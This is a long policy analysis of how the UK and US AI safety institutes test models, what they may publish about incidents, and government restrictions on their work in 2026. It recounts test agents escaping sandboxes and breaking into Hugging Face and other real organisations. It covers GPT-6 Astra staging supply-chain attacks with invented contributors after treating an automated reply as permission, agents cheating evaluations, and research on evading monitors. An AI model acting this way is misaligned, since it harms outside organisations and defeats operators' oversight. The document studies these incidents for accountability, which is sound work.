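The White House would probably expect to be told too. In October 2026 Anthropic told the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group that oversees AI policy, that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation. The force responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that officials did not explain how they would enforce this. The statement was addressed to companies, so it did not require the center to pass on what it had heard. It also did not name an office to receive reports, so the developer might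 argue that its engineer had already told the government by telling the testers. That argument would be weak, but the statement does not clearly rule it out.

#### What may be published

The center could lawfully report the 12 escapes publicly unless the information was classified or the agreement forbade it. A careful report might describe the method in general terms and omit the details of the software flaw. But the center had stopped publishing its assessments by the summer of 2026.

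The center could not safely publish the engineer's account without the developer's consent. If the agreement is a CRADA and the account is confidential commercial information, the technology transfer statute forbids publication. If not, publishing it could still violate the Trade Secrets Act. Even a brief statement that "the developer has reported a similar event" would disclose what the company most wanted to keep private.

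Once the developer announced the incident, the center could repeat the facts in the announcement, because they would no longer be confidential. The center might need the company's permission again to publish its own checks of those facts, because the logs would contain much that the company had left out. There is a precedent for leaving publication to the companies. When NIST (2025) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed security problems the center had helped find, it referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the details.

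The hospital could speak much more freely, because it would have its own network logs, not ones obtained from the developer, and neither federal statute would prevent it from publishing them. The State Department was in a similar position in the Anthropic case. A department official said that one of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The official added that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic's own report did not go into detail about the government agencies involved. The department had learned of the applications from Anthropic, but it could check its own records and say what had happened to the applications without using the company's files.

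#### Who decides

The developer has the most power over what the center can say about the hospital story, because its consent removes most of the legal obstacles. Some state laws may also require the developer to report the event to a state authority, whatever the center does.

Government officials well above the testers would probably make the decision. NIST and the Commerce Department would consider the legal risk and the effect on the other four companies, which would all notice if the center published something a developer had said on a technical call. An official with classification authority could take the decision away from them. The White House could also press the developer to disclose the incident itself. It told Anthropic in October that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", and Anthropic published its report the same day, although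 the company may have been planning to do so anyway.

The Super Intelligence Force also announced Anthropic's disclosure in its own name, without saying whether the company had agreed. An American official can therefore publicly confirm an incident when the White House wants that. The officials here were relaying what Anthropic had told them, and they did not say in their statement that the government had examined the company's logs. CAISI had no visible role in the announcement.

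If the developer and the White House both preferred silence, Congress would be the most promising route to disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not apply to Congress, and a committee could ask the center for a briefing or issue a subpoena. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator who had heard about the hospital could describe the incident on the Senate floor. Colleagues might still punish the senator for breaching the committee's confidence.

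A tester who thought the hospital's patients were in danger could report it to the Commerce Department's inspector general, and federal whistleblower law would protect that report. The law gives weaker protection to a tester who goes to the press, because it excludes public disclosures that a statute specifically prohibits. The tester's lawyer might argue that the Trade Secrets Act is too general to count as a specific prohibition, but if that argument failed, the tester could lose their job and possibly face a criminal charge.

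## What testing a model can show about a past incident

Even an institute that was legally free to speak could report only what it had found out. Both institutes learn about a developer's model mainly by running it, so their ability to confirm or deny a past incident depends largely on how much testing can reveal about it.

### How an institute tests a model

The developer first supplies a version of the model. Before a release, this is usually a snapshot from one point in development, and the public may later get a different version. After UK AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter cyber safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

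Next, the testers or the developer reduce the safeguards. Frontier models usually come with classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous activity. Developers let UK AISI switch these off so it can measure the most a model can do. The model may still have its safety training, which shapes its behavior even without filters. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company's own tests removed the filters but kept that training, and that it sometimes uses "helpful-only" versions that lack the training. A helpful-only model can show what a system is able to do, but it is a poor guide to how the ordinary version tends to behave.

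The institute then runs the model on its own systems. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times in July 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for an agent to break into. Virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's other systems. The testers left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. They turned it off for the December test.

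Afterwards the testers can read the transcript of each run, which includes every command the agent gave and the output it got back. Sometimes they can also read the model's written reasoning. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage from July in which the agent concluded that GitHub, the code-hosting site, was probably real. The testers also have their own network logs, which gave the first warning in July when the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network.

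All of this evidence comes from the institute's own test runs. The published descriptions of its evaluations do not mention access to a developer's training runs, its staff's everyday use of the model or its security logs. Incidents may start during that training or use. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Anthropic gave that model a 24-hour review before deploying its agents more widely inside the company. Anthropic says the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Long sessions on a live network are hard to reproduce in a short test, whether the company or a government runs it.

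### The deepest access so far

The institutes have sometimes had access to more than the model itself. In September 2025, AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given the institute "non-public tooling and safeguard details" for work on the companies' defences. This is the most detailed access the institute has publicly described.

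OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows what testers can do with that sort of help. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, to learn how the system was built. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. Other protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but CAISI then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which takes control of an agent by feeding it malicious instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

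CAISI had found a way to attack the product. Learning whether anyone had already used that attack against a customer would have required searching OpenAI's records of customer sessions.

UK AISI has since done work that bears more directly on internal incidents. A July 2026 post on its blog describes attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally. If the testers found that a monitor missed a certain kind of sabotage, they would have good reason to suspect that the company could have missed it too, but they would still need the company's transcripts to find a case.

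### Capability, tendency and occurrence

Testing measures a model's capabilities well and its tendencies fairly well, but on its own it is nearly useless for establishing that a particular event occurred. A model may be able to break into a network but have no tendency to do so, or it may have the tendency but never have done it.

UK AISI's December test measured capability. The institute built a hardened simulated network called Zero Energy, with no planted route in, and told the models to take over the network's research systems. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened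 cyber range* (2026), so the models might do worse against a company with such staff. The models were also following instructions, so their success is only weak evidence of what they would do unasked.

The institute's September test of GPT-6 Astra came closer to addressing that question. The testers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people download and trust. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that they put a pre-release version, with its cyber classifiers off, in a sandbox without internet access and gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. Astra then proposed attacking targets outside the exercise. It picked a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and invented contributors to submit the code. These fake contributors sent in harmless changes first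 and supported one another in comments until the simulated reviewer approved the malicious change.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. After the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

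The test shows that Astra could plan and carry out the steps of such an attack, at least in a simulation where the reviewer was part of the set-up. A real maintainer might have been harder to fool. The result is stronger as evidence of what Astra tends to do, because nobody had asked for the attack. However, the institute named simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model that notices it is in a simulation may behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The institute said only that it was "possible" that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

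OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in those tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra also describes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both sets of results could be accurate, because an agent may respect a clearly marked boundary in ordinary coding work and ignore a vaguer one after several failures at a hard task. Each rate describes behaviour under particular conditions, so the 29.2% can't be assumed to apply to whatever Astra's agents were doing inside OpenAI in August.

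None of these numbers shows whether Astra ever attacked a real project during its development. When UK AISI dealt with its own incident in July, it established what its agents had done by reading the records of the runs, and it worked with GitHub to clean up what they had left behind. It then scanned about 40,000 of its older transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reports. It later ran experiments on Mythos 5, the Anthropic model responsible for most of the trouble, to learn why the model had acted as it did.

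### From a test result to a past event

Testing is most informative about an incident when the institute has tested the model involved. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest for searching the internet for solutions, which The Decoder noted was consistent with OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. The finding makes that account more credible, but nobody could have inferred from a high rate of cheating on tests that the model had broken into Hugging Face, or when.

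The September figures could in principle help identify which model caused an incident. Suppose a maintainer finds malicious code in a project, and the developer concedes that either an Astra agent or a Sol agent wrote it. If the two had run equally often on similar tasks, and if the rates from the simulation held in real use, the odds would be about 4.6 to 1 that it was Astra. This calculation is possible only after the maintainer has found the code.

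A model tested after an incident may differ from the version involved, even if both have the same name. One of Anthropic's incidents involved an early checkpoint, or intermediate version, of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Further training could have removed the behaviour from a later version or introduced a worse one.

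The institute may never have had the model. The Indian Express reported that the Hugging Face attack also involved an undisclosed OpenAI model, which the company later took offline. Testing related models would only hint at its tendencies. UK AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, found that none of the models the institute had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The next month, the early Opus checkpoint gained access to other organisations' systems. The Trends Report was accurate about the institute's tests, but anyone who read it as an assurance about unreleased models would have been wrong.

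Testing the right model may still reveal nothing if a faulty test environment caused the incident. The environment that led to Anthropic's incidents belonged to the contractor Irregular and had an unintended internet connection. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. OpenAI (2026) described almost the same accident with one of its models, also in an environment run by Irregular. In a properly sealed environment, either model might do nothing worse than fail the exercise. An institute checking these accounts would need the original network settings and traffic logs, because Irregular has since added safeguards to the environment.

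The institute's own environments can have faults too. In some of its July runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear impossible to solve without breaking the rules. In the Zero Energy test, a router error let the models reach protected systems from the start. Such faults could cause a model to misbehave in a test in ways it never had at the company. They can't explain all the misbehaviour, since some agents in July broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

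### The arithmetic of rare events

Serious incidents may also be too rare for an ordinary test to catch. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations. If the chance of such an incident in one run is *p*, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each incident counts as one affected run, *p* is 3 in 141,006, or about 1 in 47,000, and a test of 300 runs would have a 0.6% chance of showing such an event. However, the three incidents involved six runs, because Claude attacked the same organisation in four of those runs. Counting all six doubles the rate to about 1 in 23,500 and raises the chance to 1.3%.

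| Number of test runs | Chance of seeing an event (3 affected runs in 141,006) | Chance of seeing an event (6 affected runs in 141,006) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 19% | 35% |
| 70,000 | 77% | 95% |

The institute would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an event at the higher rate. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, 70,000 runs would cost nearly $12 million, more than CAISI's annual appropriation. Many tests are much shorter and cheaper, however.

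A clean result should therefore change people's estimates very little. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a model has these incidents at the higher rate or never has them. After 300 clean runs, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 49.7%. With 95% confidence, those runs rule out only rates above about 1%. A company that made 141,006 runs at a rate of 1% would have about 1,400 affected runs, and its model could still have passed the institute's test.

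These calculations assume that the institute's runs resemble Anthropic's and that runs do not affect one another, and both assumptions are shaky. In UK AISI's July evaluation, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%), almost 2,000 times the higher of the Anthropic rates. At 8.2%, a test of 300 runs would almost certainly produce at least one such action. But the institute counted acts milder than break-ins and had deliberately left internet access on.

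Its runs also influenced one another. One Mythos 5 agent left its account credentials in public for other agents to find, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against using these counts to compare the models, because the institute had not established that it tested them under matching conditions.

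The Anthropic average has a similar problem. It probably combines many runs in sealed environments, where a break-in was nearly impossible, with a few in faulty ones, where it was much more likely. An institute that happened to recreate the fault would be far more likely to see a break-in than the table suggests, but an institute that didn't might see none in a million runs.

Anthropic's count was also too low. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the first search left out some transcripts, and that a fourth incident, from January, surfaced in August while Anthropic was assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. If that incident took one run and belonged in the original set, the chance of seeing an incident in 300 runs would rise only to 1.5%. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude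 review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic missed the January incident at first even with its own transcripts to search, so it would be unreasonable to expect a few hundred new runs to settle whether an incident happened.

### Rerunning a reported incident

An institute can do much better if it has a detailed account of the incident, because it can then put the same model back into the same situation and see what the model does. Advocates of model access could fairly say that the arithmetic above ignores this option.

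To study its July incident, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what the model had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead with the attack would cause harm, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Testers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked at about the same rate. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in a separate analysis by Anthropic, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

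Replays can reveal rare behavior because they start close to the point where it occurs. Suppose a model gets into a particular situation once in 10,000 runs and attacks 83% of the time when it does. In 300 ordinary runs, it would have a 3% chance of reaching that situation at all. In 300 replays that began there, it would attack about 249 times. The 83% therefore doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 attacks real projects, because it leaves out how rarely the model reaches that situation.

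A result like Anthropic's would support a company's account. If a developer blamed Mythos 5 for an attack, and the model repeated it in most replays while other models rarely did, the developer would probably have named the right model. The replays would also be evidence against a claim that the attack was a freak accident.

But the institute needs a transcript or a good summary of the incident. UK AISI had one because the July incident happened on its own machines. For an incident inside a company, the developer would have to hand over the transcript, which is already a form of record access. A replay also would not prove that the transcript is genuine, because a model might respond to an invented history just as readily as to a real one. A high attack rate shows what the model would do in that situation, but not whether the situation ever occurred.

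Good behaviour in the replays would not refute the account. The original incident might have been a rare outcome, the institute might have the wrong snapshot of the model, or the replays might lack some detail of the original environment. The model might also recognise the scenario as a test, especially if its training data included news reports about the incident.

The testers can't overcome this limitation by asking the model what happened. A model normally doesn't remember earlier sessions, and its explanations of its behavior may be unreliable. In the October experiments, Mythos 5 would agree that attacking the target was harmful and then attack it anyway.

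A replay also leaves out the people involved, so it can't show what the operators had authorised or how quickly they stepped in. In the earlier hospital example, the center could replay the engineer's story and find that the model nearly always escaped through the software server. That would be good evidence that the engineer was describing something this model does. The center would still need logs from the developer or the hospital to find out whether the model had reached the hospital and how long it stayed there before anyone noticed.

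## What the institutes have published and how their work has been restricted

Both institutes have tested AI models and published results on what the models can do, how their safeguards fail, and how the models behaved in tests. Neither institute appears to have published findings from its own checks about an event at a company. The closest is UK AISI's account of its July 2026 incident, which happened on the institute's own machines.

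### The published record

In May 2024, UK AISI published its first results, from tests of five publicly available models it did not name. Several solved simple cybersecurity challenges but struggled with harder ones, according to City AM's *UK's AI Safety Institute set to open in San Francisco*. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it was "the first time we've been able to share some details" of its evaluation work.

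The two institutes then published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. They compared each model's skills in biology, cyber-attacks and software development with those of earlier models. In the Sonnet tests, publicly known jailbreaks usually got past the model's built-in safeguards.

TIME reported that UK AISI had tested 16 models by January 2025 but rarely published the results. Its published results cover the five unnamed models and the two in the joint reports, so at least nine of the 16 seem to have gone unreported.

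After 2024, most of the American center's public assessments covered Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported on three models from DeepSeek, and it later assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI. Anyone can download these models, so the center did not need an agreement with their makers. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. Those reports contain very little about the American companies that give the center early access.

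The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, compared with four published reports, the two joint ones and the two on Chinese models. That count may miss a few reports, and one report can cover several evaluations, but even twice as many would leave most of the work unpublished. Some of the models were still unreleased, so ordinary commercial confidentiality may explain part of the gap.

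Developers publish some of the institutes' findings in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In July 2026 Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found none or reported them privately. Because developers write the cards, readers can't tell what institute findings a company left out.

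### When results come out

| Model | When tested | Results published | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five unnamed models | After release | May 2024, UK | Capability, safeguard weakness |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Before release in October 2024 | November 2024, joint | Capability, safeguard weakness |
| o1 | Before release in December 2024 | December 2024, joint | Capability |
| Three DeepSeek models | After release | September 2025, US | Capability, safeguard weakness |
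| GPT-6 Astra | Before release in September 2026 | September 2026, UK | Behaviour in a test |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Pre-release version | December 2026, UK | Capability |

The institutes tested several of these models before release, but the results generally came out afterwards, often within a few weeks. Results may never come out for a model that a company tests internally and then abandons. This matters because unreleased models have caused some incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, which involved an undisclosed OpenAI model.

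Outsiders don't know whether developers review the institutes' reports before publication. Developers usually learn of the findings early, because both institutes give them feedback. OpenAI's public response to UK AISI's December results is weak evidence that the company did not control their wording, though it may have seen a draft.

### How the White House restricted the American center

The Commerce Department announced the center's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The announcement was gone from the department's website by the following Monday, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department did not explain why. Hindustan Times later reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order on AI. The removal hid little because newspapers had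 already reported the agreements.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier proposal would have given the government 90 days of early access to models instead of 30. It also suggests the arrangement may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and harm to its reputation. Classified benchmarks determine which models the order covers, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026), so outsiders can't apply the test.

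Within about a week of the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who advises the president on cybersecurity, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments. The halt was to last while the government implemented the order, according to Hindustan Times. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model evaluation. They also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memorandum from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI.

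OpenAI, at least, did not seem to want CAISI sidelined. It called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, and talked with the administration about preserving the center's power.

Even so, CAISI had little influence on policy. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before export controls took the model offline, and that officials elsewhere made the decision. If the center wrote an assessment, the halt would have kept it from the public.

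The administration finished the testing framework required by the order at the start of August. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the administration reviewed the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but would not publish it. On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its restrictions on access to advanced models. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. MeriTalk reported that the senators complained of a "black-box" process and argued that it could push customers towards Chinese models.

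Congress also began asking about the halted reports in August, according to AP, though the letter was not about them. In November AP reported that the center had still not resumed publishing its research and that the White House had not answered specific questions about it. The halt had therefore continued for three months after the framework was drafted. Officials may regard the order as still being implemented, or they may have no plan to lift the halt.

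The center has published at least one document since June, but that document does not assess any models. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, appeared on 16 October. It gives developers ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, including collecting evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

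NIST also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that actions caused by an attacker's malicious instructions do not count. The operator need not have lost control for long, so an escape that was caught within seconds could qualify as a control incident without being a loss-of-control event as defined here. The center has now published terms for describing incidents, but no finding that one occurred at a named company.

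### The Protect Democracy case

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the testing framework and related records. Ten days later, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a court declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The group appealed the next day and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the cyber director's office, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House science office.

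The group narrowed its request later that month. It asked for:

- the text of the framework
- the terms for companies taking part in a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE
- the documents identifying "trusted partners", the organisations cleared to use a model before its general release
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement reached with the administration in September, but on 30 October the government withheld all the records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that there were 30 records, totaling 60 pages.

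| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; another statute; privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; another statute; confidential business information |

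Officials were writing to companies about trusted partners five weeks before the date on the framework, and they were still doing so two weeks after Protect Democracy sued.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request for the framework. He argued in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that the cyber director's office and the agencies carrying out the order do not have executive privilege. American courts also generally don't let agencies withhold a policy they have adopted by calling it internal deliberation. A finished framework that officials have already shown to companies looks more like an adopted policy than a draft. Even if a court agrees, Protect Democracy could still lose the case, because the national security exemption can cover a final policy too.

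Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. A ruling would not decide whether the public may see an incident report or a CAISI assessment, because the group's narrowed request covers neither. The government argues, among other things, that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects the framework and the messages about trusted partners. That argument could still matter for incidents. The Act gives companies legal protection when they voluntarily share information about cyber threats, so a developer that reported a break-in by its own agent might claim the same protection. As of November, the Act was due to lapse in early December unless Congress renewed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

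Two days after Bot Mutiny's report, AP published an article on the center's informal reporting to a White House office. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought the arrangement might bring the center more prominence and money. AP did not identify any findings the White House had changed. Still, the arrangement would give the White House an earlier chance to influence what the center writes, in addition to its control over publication.

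### The September restriction on UK access

The cyber director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from UK AISI until after American testing. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

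The request came as the two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the decision to the White House order. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

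The restriction may have been narrower than the official's remark suggests, because UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month. One possible explanation is that American testers had finished with Astra first.

On 12 October, Narayan said the government had worked with Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Butcher writes that, according to the Telegraph, the restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the change, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

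Neither government appears to have published the terms, so it isn't clear whether American testers still go first. Narayan was confident about access to the latest models but warned that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute's December results on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra show that it did get access to at least one OpenAI model.

While such a restriction lasts, the institute can't rerun an incident involving a withheld model the way it did with Mythos 5, and outsiders might not know that it has lost this ability. The public learned of the request from the press. De Zoete's September letter acknowledged the lack of access to Mythos 5.1, but The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss.

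### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The national security argument is strongest for the details of tests. An adversary could learn from a published benchmark which abilities worry the government. The White House goes further. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a spokesperson said of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

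Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, writes in The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but that he sees none for hiding how the program works. Semafor reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right have asked for the framework's release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. Allen adds that the framework lets the executive branch influence which companies may release models and who may use them, and that this administration has retaliated against AI companies before.

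Chilson's distinction also applies to incidents. Announcing that a company's agent had broken into an outside network in March would help an adversary very little. Publishing the exploit the agent used could help a lot, at least until someone fixed the flaw. National security is therefore a good reason to redact much of an incident report, but usually not to hide that the incident happened.

The other argument for secrecy, which the court accepted in the nuclear power case, is that companies will tell the government less if it publishes what they say. UK AISI's record offers some evidence against a broad version of this argument. In September it published an unflattering account of GPT-6 Astra's attacks on targets outside a test, and by December it had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But the September results came from the institute's own tests. An engineer who mentions an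 escaped agent on a private call takes a different risk, and the company might well stop such calls if the institute made the story public. This is untested with AI companies, because neither institute appears to have published something a company told it in confidence.

### Changes since early November

There is no sign that CAISI has started publishing model assessments again. In November, members of the White House's AI task force discussed progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to IBTimes UK. The administration has not announced any mandatory reporting.

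Congress may press AI companies harder about safety incidents. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party's oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence community to assess the causes of AI malfunctions. The caucus would also ask companies for explanations, but it has no subpoena power of its own.

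Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes by 1 December.

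## The incidents of 2026 and what each institute said about them

Developers themselves disclosed most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026, sometimes months afterwards. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have been the first to announce an incident at a company, or to have published its own check of one. UK AISI did publish a detailed account of agents that targeted real people in July, but it had been running those agents itself.

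### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test broke into Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote in a September letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) that the agents had escaped their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. According to ITPro, they got into Hugging Face's production database, which its live service runs on.

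Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected the activity three days later, on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It disclosed their role on 21 July.

Hugging Face could tell from its own systems that somebody had broken in, but it needed OpenAI's records to learn that the intruder was a group of test agents acting without authorisation. OpenAI had not made the connection before 19 July, so even an institute with excellent access to OpenAI would have had nothing to confirm for most of that first week.

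There seems to be no public record of when OpenAI told either institute about the attack, or whether it did so before 21 July. In August, UK AISI mentioned "recent incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic", without claiming separate knowledge of them. CAISI appears to have made no public comment. Two private organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack in August.

### Anthropic's breaches

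On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems.

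Anthropic found the breaches by searching its own transcripts. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, later told Australian MPs that the company had reviewed transcripts after the Hugging Face attack, so it probably learned of these three in the second half of July. It found the fourth, the January incident with the early Opus checkpoint, in August and disclosed it in September.

Suppose a minister had asked UK AISI in May whether any Claude model had ever broken into another organisation. The institute might have asked Anthropic, which could have truthfully answered that it knew of no such case. If the institute had relied on that answer to reassure the minister, it would have been sincerely mistaken.

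In a further disclosure in October, Anthropic said that models had used government and other systems without authorisation. This time a government body, the State Department, added information of its own, because it could check its records of the visa applications that a test model had submitted.

### The Australian government websites

In June, an OpenAI agent got into a private statistics portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The data were "non-sensitive", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing a generic inbox on 10 September, ten to fourteen weeks after the breach.

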